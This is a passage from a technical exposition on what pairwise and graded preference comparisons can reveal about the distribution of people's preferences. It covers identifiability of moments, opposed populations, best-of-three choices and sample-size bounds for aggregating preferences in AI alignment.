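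Training a separate model for every value of η would take a lot of compute. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a method that maximises a power mean by solving a series of problems with ordinary weighted averages. It also constructs small portfolios of models that contain a near-best model for each of a wide range of aggregation rules. People can then compare a few models without first agreeing on η. In the ten-person example, a portfolio of B, E and D contains a best option for every η from zero upwards.

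## What one comparison per person reveals

A planner who can ask each person for only one comparison, but can ask as many people as she likes, can learn the average type and so find the option with the highest mean utility. In general she can't learn the second moment, so she can't compute the dispersion-adjusted mean. The exception is a population in which no two people have exactly opposite preferences.

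### Recovering the average type

In a procedure described by Ge and colleagues, the planner picks a random person and a random direction q, with all directions equally likely. She finds two options whose features differ in that direction and asks whether the person prefers the first. A person of type θ says yes if θ·q is positive. After asking many people, she adds up the directions that got a yes and divides by the number of people asked, including those who said no.

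For a single type θ, we can compute this average by writing q = tθ + w, where w is perpendicular to θ. The answer depends only on the sign of t, so the direction tθ − w gets the same answer as q. The two directions are equally likely, so the perpendicular parts cancel and the average is c_d·θ, where c_d is the average of t with negative values replaced by zero. Since c_d is the same for every type, averaging over the population gives c_d·M₁, and the planner can recover M₁ by dividing by c_d.

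With two features, t is the cosine of the angle between q and θ, so

c₂ = (1/2π) ∫ cos x dx from −π/2 to π/2 = 1/π.

With three features, t is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, because slices of a sphere with the same thickness have the same surface area. Hence

c₃ = ½ ∫ t dt from 0 to 1 = 1/4.

The general formula is c_d = Γ(d/2) / (2√π·Γ((d+1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For large d this is about 0.4/√d, or 0.013 when d = 1,000. Most random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given type, so a single answer gives little information about that type.

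In the earlier population, half the people have type (1, 0) and half have type (0.6, 0.8). The first half says yes when the angle of q from the first axis is between −90° and 90°, and the second half when it is between about −37° and 143°. Multiplying each direction by the share of people who say yes to it, then averaging over all directions, gives (0.255, 0.127). Multiplying this average by π gives (0.8, 0.4), which is M₁.

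Counting each no to q as a yes to −q would double the average and use every answer. For the same number of people, this would roughly halve the squared error.

If two populations give the same share of yes answers to every question, the procedure produces the same M₁ for both. The average type is therefore identifiable, and so is the option with the highest mean utility. That option may not win a vote. In the ten-person example, B has a higher mean utility than A, but the two tie. The planner can infer amounts of utility from yes-or-no answers only because every type has length 1. If some people cared more strongly than others, the procedure would still give everyone equal weight.

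### Opposed populations

Two equal camps with opposite preferences, as in the earlier example, show why one comparison per person cannot reveal the second moment. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The camps have types e₁ and −e₁ in the first population, and e₂ and −e₂ in the second. Two people with opposite types give opposite answers to any question unless both are indifferent, which almost never happens when questions are drawn at random. Every question therefore gets 50% yes in both populations, even though the options e₁ and e₂ affect the two populations very differently.

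| | e₁ in first population | e₂ in first population | e₁ in second population | e₂ in second population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20th percentile | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Both the dispersion-adjusted mean and the 20th percentile select e₂ in the first population and e₁ in the second. The planner can't tell the populations apart by adapting her questions to earlier answers, because each new person is equally likely to give either answer in both. Whichever option she chooses, its dispersion-adjusted mean could be α below the other's. If she can blend the options, she can hedge with (½, ½), which has a standard deviation of ½ in either population. Asking each person a second question would distinguish the populations, because it would show how the two answers are correlated.

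### Odd and even parts

The economists Gautier and Kitamura (2011), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, explain exactly what such answers leave out. Let f(θ) be the density of people at type θ, and split it into an odd part and an even part:

f⁻(θ) = (f(θ) − f(−θ))/2,

f⁺(θ) = (f(θ) + f(−θ))/2.

The odd part changes sign between opposite types, the even part does not, and together they add up to f. The people who say yes to q are those whose types lie in the hemisphere centred on q. Exactly one of any two opposite types lies in that hemisphere, so the even part always contributes half of the population. The share of yes answers is therefore

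½ + (the total of f⁻ over the hemisphere centred on q).

The even part has no effect on the answers, but the planner can recover the odd part. With two features, she can compare questions whose directions differ by a small angle. As the question's direction q turns, people at the leading edge of its half-circle start to say yes, while people at the trailing edge, who have the opposite types, stop. The share of yes answers changes at a rate equal to the density at the leading edge minus the density at the trailing edge, which is twice the odd part at the leading edge.

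We can also see this by writing f as a sum of waves around the circle. Integrating a wave of n cycles over a half-circle multiplies it by 2·sin(nπ/2)/n. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 this factor is 2, 0, −2/3, 0 and 2/5, so waves with an even number of cycles disappear. For more than two features, Gautier and Kitamura use spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, and the same pattern holds.

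One comparison per person therefore identifies M₁, M₃, M₅ and all the other odd moments, because a product of an odd number of weights changes sign between opposite types, so its average depends only on f⁻. The even moments depend only on f⁺ and in general are not identifiable. The three-peak populations from earlier have the same first and second moments, but one comparison per person is enough to distinguish them. If the peaks are shrunk to points, a third of the plus population and two-thirds of the minus population answer yes to a question in the direction (1, 0).

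The odd part does put some limits on the even part, because a density can't be negative. This requires f⁺ to be at least as large as |f⁻| everywhere. Let s be the total of |f⁻| over the whole sphere, which is between 0 and 1. We can then write

f = 2·max(f⁻, 0) + (f⁺ − |f⁻|).

The first term covers a share s of the population, and the answers determine it. The second term covers the remaining 1 − s, who form evenly matched pairs of opposite types that could be anywhere on the sphere. For an option of length 1, the planner therefore knows the second moment of utility to within 1 − s.

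For example, suppose 80% of people have type e₁, 10% have e₂ and 10% have −e₂. Replacing the last two groups with equal numbers of e₁ and −e₁ gives a second population, with 90% e₁ and 10% −e₁. In both populations, 90% say yes if the first entry of q is positive and 10% if it is negative. Option e₁ has a mean of 0.8 in both, but its standard deviation is 0.4 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Here s = 0.8, and the second moments, 0.8 and 1, differ by the full 1 − s.

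### Populations without opposites

If s = 1, there is no room for matched pairs, and one comparison per person determines the whole distribution. This happens when no type occurs together with its exact opposite. Wherever f(θ) is positive, f(−θ) is then zero, so f⁻(θ) = f(θ)/2. At the opposite point f⁻ is negative, and where neither type occurs it is zero. Hence

f(θ) = 2f⁻(θ) wherever f⁻(θ) is positive, and f(θ) = 0 everywhere else.

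Economists came across this exception in purchase data, where each observation may be one person's decision whether to buy a product. Gautier and Kitamura take the key condition from a 1998 paper by Ichimura and Thompson, who assumed that all types lie in some hemisphere. This is true if everybody dislikes paying more, because a person with the opposite type would prefer higher prices. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which hemisphere.

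Prices also make it easier to see how one answer per person can reveal the spread of preferences. Suppose a planner offers the same improvement to different people at different prices. The share who accept at a given price is the share willing to pay at least that much, so varying the price traces out the distribution of willingness to pay. She can do the same for every combination of improvements. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions for all these combinations determine the joint distribution of what people would pay for each feature. This method fails in the opposed populations because no feature serves as money.

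The hemisphere condition is stronger than necessary. Gautier and Le Pennec (2017), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model*, point out that it implies near-unanimity on some question, at least in the limit. They require only that no type and its opposite both occur. Three equal groups clustered tightly around 0°, 120° and 240° meet this weaker condition because no two groups are opposites. They fail the hemisphere condition because no half-circle contains all three, and nearly every question splits them two to one.

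A planner with unlimited answers could check the condition by computing f⁻ and seeing whether s = 1. Gautier and Kitamura also note that the hemisphere condition is testable.

This exception can apply to Nash welfare, although Ge and colleagues write that one comparison per person cannot generally support either Nash welfare or the dispersion-adjusted mean. The Nash welfare of an option φ makes sense only if θ·φ is positive for everyone, which means that all types lie in the hemisphere centred on φ. One comparison per person is then enough to determine the Nash welfare of φ. The argument fails if the planner makes utilities positive by adding a constant, as in some of the earlier examples, because two people with opposite types can then both have positive utility.

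The distribution is much easier to determine in principle than to estimate. Suppose half of a population has a type at 89° and the other half at −89°. Everyone puts a little weight on the first feature, so nobody has an exact opposite. But only about 1% of random questions have a direction within 1° of e₁ or −e₁. The other 99% split this population evenly, just as they would the opposed populations.

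Gautier and Le Pennec prove that estimates generally improve slowly as more people are added, and more slowly when there are more features. If the density has roughly two derivatives, halving the worst-case error eventually requires about 23 times as many people with three features and about 2,900 times as many with ten. Smooth, simple distributions are easier to estimate. In their simulations with three features and a single cluster of types, the total absolute error in the estimated density averaged 53% with 3,000 people and 32% with 10,000.

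### Normally distributed utilities

Assuming that utilities follow a normal distribution doesn't solve the problem, even though such a distribution has only means, variances and correlations to learn. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the correlated probit model, in which a random person's utilities from a fixed list of options have a joint normal distribution. It shows that with three or more options, infinitely many such distributions imply the same choice probabilities for every pair of options, even after the researcher fixes the units and zero point of utility.

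If all options have the same mean, every comparison splits people evenly, as in the earlier normal model. The opposed populations had the same problem, because a normal distribution centred on zero also contains people with opposite preferences in equal numbers.

When the mean utilities μᵢ and μⱼ differ, the share of people who prefer option i to option j is Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/sᵢⱼ), where sᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's utilities from the two options and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This share therefore determines only the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation. Three options give three such ratios, but there are two unknown differences between means and three unknown standard deviations. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, fixing it removes one of these five unknowns, which still leaves four. The table shows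 two populations that comparisons of these options cannot distinguish.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Mean difference and standard deviation, population 1 | Mean difference and standard deviation, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 or 2 | 84% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Option 2 or 3 | 84% | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Option 1 or 3 | 92% | 2 and 1.41 | 3 and 2.12 |

The planner can still maximize the mean, because a normal distribution is symmetric, so the majority always prefers the option with the higher mean. But the planner can't tell how much higher that mean is or how unequal the benefits are.

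When the means differ, the difficulty comes from having too few questions. If people could also compare blends of the options, and utility were linear in the blend, the planner could find the means up to a common scale by looking for comparisons that split people evenly. The ratios for the other comparisons would then give her the standard deviations on the same scale. Only the case of equal means would remain unsolved.

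### Questions in every direction

The linear model has no such shortage, because Ge and colleagues assume that for every direction q the planner can find a prompt and two responses whose features differ in that direction. This assumption strengthens their negative result, because if no question can separate the opposed populations, a smaller set of questions can't either. But it makes their positive result a best case, and they leave open the problem of learning from a restricted set of questions.

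Some departures from the assumption are harmless. Half of the directions are enough, since the answer to −q is the reverse of the answer to q. The directions also don't have to be equally common, as long as the planner corrects for the differences in frequency. Gautier and Kitamura divide each answer by the estimated density of questions in its direction, with a floor on the density so that a few rare questions don't dominate the result.

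The uncorrected average can be badly wrong. Suppose everyone has type (0.6, 0.8), and the differences between the options follow independent normal distributions with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The uncorrected average of the differences that people accept is then proportional to (2.4, 0.8). The planner would conclude that the first feature matters three times as much as the second, when it actually matters less.

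Missing directions are a bigger problem, because they can prevent the planner from maximizing even mean utility. Suppose there are three features, but the available options differ only in the first two. In one population, half the people have type (1, 0, 0) and half have type (0, 0.6, 0.8). In another, half have type (0.6, 0, 0.8) and half have type (0, 1, 0). Every available question gets the same answers in both populations. But the option (1, 0, 0) has a mean utility of 0.5 in the first population and 0.3 in the second, while (0, 1, 0) has 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Even after asking every available question, the planner cannot tell which option has the higher mean. Each person's weight vector has length 1, but the answers do not show how much of that length comes from the first two weights.

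A developer who compares responses to a limited range of prompts could easily be in this position, because there may not be a pair of texts for every direction in the embedding space. Purchase data have gaps too. Gautier and Kitamura cover every direction by assuming that product features can take any value, which rules out features with an upper limit or only a few possible levels.

A planner can fill such gaps by assuming that types vary smoothly across the population. Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric Classes for Identification in Random Coefficients Models*, prove that questions from a small patch of directions can then be enough, provided that no type and its opposite both occur. If the odd part of the density is smooth enough, the share of yes answers on the patch determines the share everywhere else, much as a short piece of a polynomial's graph determines the whole curve.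 This requires far more smoothness than a few derivatives and excludes, for instance, a population made up of a few distinct clusters with nobody in between. Extrapolating from the patch can also turn small errors in the measured shares into large ones in the directions the planner never asked about.

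## What a second or a richer answer per person adds

One comparison per person cannot distinguish between the two opposed populations described earlier. The e₁ population has types e₁ = (1, 0) and −e₁, and the e₂ population has types e₂ = (0, 1) and −e₂. The planner could instead ask each person two questions, with directions 45° on either side of e₁.

| Type | Question at 45° | Question at −45° |
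|---|---|---|
| e₁ | yes | yes |
| −e₁ | no | no |
| e₂ | yes | no |
| −e₂ | no | yes |

Each person's two answers always agree in the e₁ population and never agree in the e₂ population, although half of each population answers yes to each question. The planner can therefore tell which population she faces and choose the option with no spread.

The second question must differ from the first, because a person in this model always answers the same question the same way. One fixed pair of questions is also not enough in general. If half the people had types at 40° and half at 220°, everyone's two answers would again agree, but the standard deviation of the option (1, 0) would be 0.77 instead of 1. The planner therefore needs pairs of questions in many directions.

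### Keeping a person's answers together

If the planner puts all the answers into one list without recording which came from the same person, she gets half yes and half no from both populations and learns nothing from the second question. A random code shared by each person's two answers is enough to link them, so she doesn't need names.

Much of the data used to train language models lacks even this. Ge and colleagues note that such datasets typically don't keep annotator identifiers. Halpern and colleagues report that developers often split a ranking of several responses into separate pairs. They also report that most of the methods in their survey use only the share of people who prefer one response to another. These shares are identical in the e₁ and e₂ populations, so such methods would treat the two alike even if the data included annotator identifiers.

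People sometimes give more than one answer. By January 2024, LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). That is an average of 2.7 votes per user, but it doesn't show how many users voted more than once.

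Repeating the same question is useful when answers are partly random. If a question splits people evenly, half may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may be answering at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one anonymous answer per person cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated answers can. Suppose half of the people say yes 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Answers from two different people then disagree 50% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 18% of the time. If everyone answered yes or no with equal probability, both rates would be 50%. The gap between the two rates measures the lasting part of the disagreement. This assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers a random first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm preference.

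A third possibility is that people have no preference and choose only because they have to. Repeating the question doesn't reveal how many people are in this position, but Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain does.

### A formula for k answers

To find the kth moment, Ge and colleagues extend the procedure that recovers the average type from one answer. For each person, the planner picks k random directions q₁, …, qₖ independently of one another. If the person says yes to all k questions, she records q₁ ⊗ … ⊗ qₖ, the array of all products of one entry from each direction. Otherwise she records zero. Then

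Mₖ = (average of the recorded arrays over everyone asked) / c_dᵏ,

where c_d is the same constant as before.

The reason is that, for one person of type θ, the direction of a single random question, counted as zero after a no, averages to c_d·θ. The person's k directions are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages, c_dᵏ·θ ⊗ … ⊗ θ. Averaging this over the population gives c_dᵏ·Mₖ.

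In the earlier example, half the people have type (1, 0) and half have type (0.6, 0.8). With k = 2, the average array has 0.0689 and 0.0324 on its diagonal and 0.0243 off it. Dividing by c₂², which is 1/π², gives 0.68, 0.32 and 0.24, the entries of M₂. The planner can get M₁ from either of the two answers, so she can now compute the dispersion-adjusted mean of any option.

With two random questions, only a quarter of the answer pairs are yes to both, so this version wastes most of the data. The planner can use all of it by recording q₁ ⊗ q₂ when the two answers agree and −q₁ ⊗ q₂ when they differ, and dividing the average by 4c_d². The second moment then depends only on how often people's two answers agree for each pair of questions, whether on yes or on no.

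### Why two answers are enough

Ge and colleagues also prove that two questions per person are enough to determine every moment, and therefore the whole distribution of types, even though the formula seems to require ten questions per person for the tenth moment.

One answer per person reveals the odd moments, and a second answer reveals the even ones. Any product of an even number of weights splits into two products of odd numbers of weights, for example θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄ = θ₁ · (θ₂θ₃θ₄). The planner can use a person's first answer for one factor and their second answer for the other.

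With two features, a type is an angle t and the direction of a question is an angle a. If the planner gives each yes a weight of π·cos a and each no a weight of zero, the average over all directions is cos t. If she weights each yes by −3π·cos 3a instead, the average is cos 3t. Weights of this kind exist for every wave with an odd number of cycles but for none with an even number. Now let the second question have an independent direction b. Multiplying the weight π·cos a for the first answer by −3π·cos 3b for the second gives, on average,

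cos t · cos 3t = (cos 2t + cos 4t)/2.

Using π·cos a and π·cos b instead gives cos²t = (1 + cos 2t)/2, and hence cos 2t. Subtracting cos 2t leaves cos 4t. The planner can continue in this way, getting cos 6t from cos t · cos 5t, and do the same for the sines. With more than two features, the proof uses spherical harmonics instead of these waves.

Two populations show what a second answer per person adds to knowing M₂. Each has four equal groups, with types at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in the first population and at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° in the second. The first three moments are the same in both, and so is the dispersion-adjusted mean of every option. But the 20th percentile of the option (1, 0) is −1 in the first population and −0.71 in the second. A single question splits both populations evenly, but if the planner asks everyone about the directions 60° and −60°, the two answers agree for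 half of the people in the first population and for nobody in the second.

Two linked answers therefore determine all the objectives discussed so far, including those that no finite number of moments gives exactly. Asking the same people more questions can only reduce the number of people the planner has to ask.

A second answer from each person does not reveal preferences along directions in which the available options never differ. In the earlier example with three features, the options differ only in the first two, so both populations answer alike however many comparisons each person makes.

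### Graded comparisons

The planner can ask whether the person prefers one option to the other by at least a set amount τ, instead of asking a second question. In the linear model, the person says yes if θ·q is at least τ, where q is the difference between the two options and τ is between 0 and 1. The vector q must have length 1 for this question, whereas only its direction matters for an ordinary comparison.

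Let q = e₁ and τ = 0.5. Half of the e₁ population says yes, and nobody in the e₂ population does. One answer per person is now enough to tell the two populations apart, because two people with opposite types can both say no instead of having to give opposite answers.

Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. With two features, the people who say yes are those whose types lie within an angle A of the question, where cos A = τ. Summing a wave of n cycles over this arc multiplies the wave by 2·sin(nA)/n. For an ordinary comparison, A is 90° and the factor is zero for every even n. For a smaller angle, the factor is zero only if nA is a multiple of 180°. This can't happen when n is 1 or 2, so any threshold between 0 and 1 reveals the first two moments. The same is true with more features.

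At some values of τ, the answers give no information about certain higher moments. With τ = 0.5, A is 60° and every third wave disappears. A population with three equal groups at 0°, 120° and 240° then gives the same answers as one with three equal groups at 60°, 180° and 300°. Whatever direction the planner asks about, one of the three groups is within 60° of it, so a third of the people say yes in both populations (unless a group lies exactly on the threshold). An ordinary comparison would have distinguished them. The same problem affects the fourth moment at τ = 0.71 and the fifth at τ = 0.31 and 0.81.

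A threshold picked at random has zero probability of hitting a blind spot exactly, but it will be near a blind spot for some high moment. The planner has to divide by a factor that is zero at the blind spot and close to zero nearby, which magnifies any sampling error. Ge and colleagues therefore give no bound on the number of people that graded comparisons require.

The threshold also has to suit the number of features. With 1,000 features, θ·q for a random question is typically about 0.03 in size, so hardly anyone would say yes at τ = 0.5.

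Graded answers can show how much of a person's type lies in the features the planner can ask about, which no number of ordinary comparisons can do. In the example with missing directions, half of each population puts no weight on the first feature. The other half puts a weight of 1 on it in the first population and 0.6 in the second. If the planner asks about q = (1, 0, 0) with τ = 0.7, half of the first population says yes and nobody in the second does.

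Some developers use eight-point scales, which have seven boundaries, each a threshold. The middle boundary is the ordinary comparison, and developers who keep only that comparison discard the other six. But using the other six requires "strongly prefer" to mean the same amount of utility to everyone, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting strength of preference properly is not simple.

Response times might provide similar information without an extra question, since people tend to choose faster when one option is much better for them. If speed depended on the utility difference in the same way for everybody, response time would measure strength of preference. But some people read faster than others and some questions take longer to read, so the planner would have to correct for these differences.

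### Choosing the best of three

Offering a third option also gets more from one answer. Let the options be X = (1, 0), Y = (0, −1) and Z = (0, 1). A person who chooses X prefers it to both Y and Z, so one choice gives two comparisons by the same person. The differences X − Y and X − Z point in the directions 45° and −45° from the opening example. Half of the e₁ population chooses X, and nobody in the e₂ population does.

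Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such choices solve the problem they had found with pairs when utilities are normally distributed. They first recover the share of people who hold each complete ranking. Anyone who prefers option 2 to option 3 either picks option 2 from all three or ranks the options 1, 2, 3. So the share with that ranking is the share who prefer 2 to 3 minus the share who pick 2 from all three.

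These shares reveal how the differences between utilities are correlated. The difference between options 1 and 2 plus the difference between options 2 and 3 equals the difference between options 1 and 3, so the standard deviations of the three differences form the sides of a triangle, and the correlations determine its angles. The angles give the relative sizes of the standard deviations but not their absolute sizes. The planner can't expect more, since the unit of utility is arbitrary. With more than three options, triangles that share a side put all the standard deviations on one scale.

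The two normal populations in the earlier table agree on every comparison of a pair. When they choose among all three options, the shares differ:

| | Pick option 1 | Pick option 2 | Pick option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 81.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Population 2 | 79.1% | 14.0% | 6.9% |

The differences are only a point or two, so detecting them would take a large sample. Choices among options also show only how a person's utilities differ between those options. Something that makes a person better off by the same amount whatever the group chooses doesn't change any of their answers, but it does affect the inequality an egalitarian planner cares about.

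Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the method by using a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's preference between two others. They compared Gaussian models trained on choices between two items and among three with a simpler logit model, which ignores correlations. The table gives the median accuracy for some of their datasets.

| Data | Logit | Normal model, pairs | Normal model, best of three |
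|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means and strong correlations | 50% | 50% | **79%** |
| Sushi that every participant ranked | 66% | 65% | **68%** |
| Jokes | **61%** | 59% | **61%** |
| Netflix films with at least 150,000 ratings | **61%** | 56% | **61%** |
| MovieLens films with at least 50,000 ratings | **59%** | 55% | **59%** |

Best-of-three data made a large difference in the simulation, which the researchers built so that only correlations could help. On real data, this data mostly undid the harm done by fitting correlations to pairs that contain no information about them. The improvement over the logit model was small or zero. The researchers attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which already predict most choices.

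The correlations changed the advice in one experiment. For a one-item sushi menu, all the models recommended fatty tuna. For a two-item menu, the logit model added ordinary tuna, while the best-of-three model recommended tuna and sea urchin, which people either love or hate. But a group that must choose one option for everybody cannot satisfy both the people who love sea urchin and those who hate it, and its high variance would count against it.

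*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a related theorem that doesn't need the normal distribution. In its linear model, people's weights can be any size, and their answers have logistic noise, so they usually but not always choose the option they like better. One choice from three options per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights. The features must be able to vary freely around zero, independently of who is answering, and very large weights must be rare enough for the moments to determine the distribution.

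They also trained language models on simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person gave one answer, and the training method had to discover the groups. Having people choose among three options instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained with each person's personality known reached 71% to 77%. Some of the gain may arise simply because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two.

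### Is any fixed number of binary answers enough?

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons cannot recover the distribution when each person answers only once. Their proof uses two opposed camps, and it fails as soon as each person answers twice. They also make a broader claim, that binary comparisons cannot provably recover the distribution from any finite number of answers per user, even with infinitely many users, and they call ternary preferences a necessity. The broader claim would contradict the two-answer theorem.

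Suppose the weights are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in one population and (0, 2) and (0, −2) in another, and everyone is asked twice to choose between two options that differ by (1, 0). In the first population, half of the people choose the first option with probability 0.88 and the rest with probability 0.12, so about 40% choose it both times. In the second population, everyone is indifferent, so only 25% choose it both times.

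In fact, two binary answers identify the whole distribution under the same conditions as their theorem about three options, provided that a person's answers are independent given their weights. For options that differ little, the probability of a yes is

½ + x/4 − x³/48 + …,

where x is the utility difference. Apart from the ½, only odd powers appear, so one answer reveals only the odd moments of the weights. The probability of two yeses contains products such as x·y³, where y is the utility difference in the second question, and these reveal the even moments. This is the same division of labour as in the noise-free case. Ge and colleagues also extend their own theorem to noisy answers, for types of length 1.

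Chidambaram and colleagues consider many binary answers per person and conclude that the number of answers per person must grow with the number of features. That is true if the aim is to learn each individual's weights, as a personalised chatbot would need to. A planner who chooses one option for everybody needs only the distribution of weights, and can learn it by combining two answers from each of many people.

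However, a fixed number of answers per person is not always enough for a planner. Aiyer and Shao want to rank a fixed list of language models by average utility, without assuming that a person's utilities for different models are related. They can ask a person to compare the same two models repeatedly, with logistic noise in the answers, but they cannot vary how much the models differ. If a person chooses the first model with probability p, then d answers from each person reveal only the averages of p, p², …, pᵈ across people. The utility difference is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p, so no finite d gives its average exactly.

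Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking must detect, and that this rate is achievable. One of their algorithms varies the number of repeats at random, so a few people answer many times but the average per person stays constant however small the gap. In the linear model, two answers suffice because the planner can choose new pairs of options and knows how each person's utilities for them are related.

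## How many people must be asked for each objective

Two linked answers per person determine every objective if the planner can ask an unlimited number of people. With a limited number, her estimates of the moments have sampling error. Ge and colleagues calculate how many people are enough if she picks them at random and asks about random directions.

In the table, d is the number of features, B is the length of the longest feature vector among the options, and ε is the largest error she accepts in the moments. The last column gives the largest error in any option's estimated score. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, its true score can be lower than the best option's by up to twice that error.

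| Objective | Answers per person | People needed, up to a constant | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | d/ε² | εB |
| Dispersion-adjusted mean | 2 | d·log d/ε² | √3·(α + 1)·B·√ε |
| Average logarithm, from k moments | k | (2π)^k·k·d^⌈k/2⌉·log d/ε² | only for exact moments |
| Quantile | 2 | no bound | none |

Here ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. The guarantees can fail with a small probability, but reducing that probability from one in 20 to one in 400 at most doubles the number of people who must be asked.

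To halve the guaranteed error for the mean, the planner must halve ε, which requires asking 4 times as many people. For the dispersion-adjusted mean, the error is proportional to √ε, so halving it requires dividing ε by four and asking 16 times as many people.

### Where the square root comes from

Let B = 1. If M₁ and M₂ are accurate to within ε, an option's estimated variance is wrong by at most 3ε: ε from the second moment and 2ε from squaring the mean. The planner then takes the square root, which is steep near zero. With ε = 0.01, an option with no spread can have an estimated variance of 0.03 and hence an estimated standard deviation of 0.17. If the true variance is 0.25, the same error moves the standard deviation only from 0.5 to 0.53.

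Write σ̂ for the estimated standard deviation. Since

σ̂ − σ = (σ̂² − σ²)/(σ̂ + σ),

the error is at most 3ε/s whenever the true standard deviation is at least s. The score is then wrong by at most ε(1 + 3α/s). This is proportional to ε, so halving it again takes only 4 times as many people. With α = 1, s = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.07, compared with 0.35 from the general formula.

The loss is therefore greatest for the most equal options, which an egalitarian planner is looking for. An estimated standard deviation also can't be below zero, so sampling noise can only make a perfectly equal option look worse than it is. Penalising the variance instead would avoid the square root but bring back the dependence on the units of utility.

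A different estimator can sometimes avoid the loss. Suppose there are two features and everyone has the same type, so all the answers fit a single type. If a share p of people had a clearly different type, some of their answers would conflict with the rest, and the planner would probably notice after asking a small multiple of 1/p people. So if n people answer without a conflict, the dissenting share is probably no more than a small multiple of 1/n. A share that small adds only about 1/√n to the standard deviation, which is the ordinary rate. Ge and colleagues do not examine whether something similar works for every population.

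### Higher moments from k answers or from two

For the kth moment, Ge and colleagues give one bound for k answers per person and another for two. Without constants and logarithms, they are

(2π)^k·k·d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² and k·(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε².

With ten features and k = 4, the first is about 6 × 10⁵/ε² and the second about 1.5 × 10¹⁵/ε².

With four answers, each one has to supply a single weight in a product of four. With two, at least one answer has to supply a product of several weights, which contains faster, higher-degree waves around the sphere, and these barely affect a yes-or-no answer. By a formula in Gautier and Le Pennec, with ten features a wave of degree 3 affects the answers 1/11 as strongly as a wave of degree 1, and a wave of degree 9 about 1/350 as strongly. The planner has to divide by these factors, which magnifies the noise. The proof for two answers also assumes that every wave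 and every entry of the array is as large as possible, while the proof for k answers uses the average size for random directions, which is much smaller.

Both bounds also cover every possible option at once. A planner interested in only one option φ of length 1 needs far fewer people. For each of a person's k answers, she can record (q·φ)/(2c_d) after a yes and its negative after a no, then multiply the k numbers. The average of this product over people is the kth moment of the option's utilities. The mean square of each factor is 1/(4c_d²d), which is 1.49 for ten features and never more than π/2. With ten features, she therefore needs at most 1.49⁴/ε², or about 5/ε², people for a root-mean-square error of ε in the fourth moment.

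With two answers per person, she can use one to estimate the utility and the other to estimate its cube. For the cube, she sets t = q·φ and records 11.6t − 42.5t³ after a yes and the negative of that after a no. The mean square of the recorded value is 4.9, so she needs at most 1.49 × 4.9/ε², or about 7.4/ε², people. That is 1.5 times as many as with four answers, whereas the two general bounds differ by a factor of more than two billion. For a list of options, she can split the people into groups and take the median of the groups' estimates, so that the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

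The same calculation for the mean gives at most 1.6/ε² people for one option, however many features there are. With ε = 0.05, this is about 630. Estimating the whole average type to that accuracy takes about 6,000 people with ten features and about 630,000 with 1,000 features.

Ge and colleagues prove only that these numbers of people are enough. They give no matching lower bound for two answers, so covering every option may take far fewer people than their bound. The factor 1/ε² is unavoidable in general, because even a planner who could read utilities directly would have an error of about σ/√n after sampling n people.

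Graded comparisons have no proven bound, but they can require fewer people than ordinary comparisons. With two features, types spread evenly around the circle and a threshold of 0.71, estimating an option's second moment takes about a quarter fewer people when each gives one graded answer than when each gives two ordinary answers.

### The logarithm and the quantile

The guarantee for the average logarithm covers the error from replacing the logarithm with a polynomial, and it assumes the moments are known exactly. When the moments are estimated, the polynomial's coefficients multiply the estimation errors.

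If all utilities lie between 0.25 and 1, three moments keep the replacement error below 0.01. The polynomial is

ln u ≈ −2.53 + 5.75u − 5.09u² + 1.87u³.

If each moment is wrong by ε, the result can be wrong by as much as 12.7ε, where 12.7 is the sum of the absolute values of the last three coefficients. With ten features and three answers per person, the calculation for a single option shows that about three million people are enough to keep this second error to 0.01 as well.

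If utilities can be as low as 0.01, the planner needs 19 moments, and the coefficients add up to about 7 × 10¹¹. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would then require moments accurate to 14 decimal places. No survey could achieve this, since errors shrink only with the square root of the number of people asked.

Quantiles are even harder to reach in this way. In the earlier example with utilities spread evenly between −1 and 1, guaranteeing the 20th percentile to within 0.2 took about 200 moments. *Testing noisy low-degree polynomials for sparsity* (2025) restates a bound by Kong and Valiant that includes the effect of noise. If two distributions on this interval have nearly the same first k moments, their Wasserstein distance is at most

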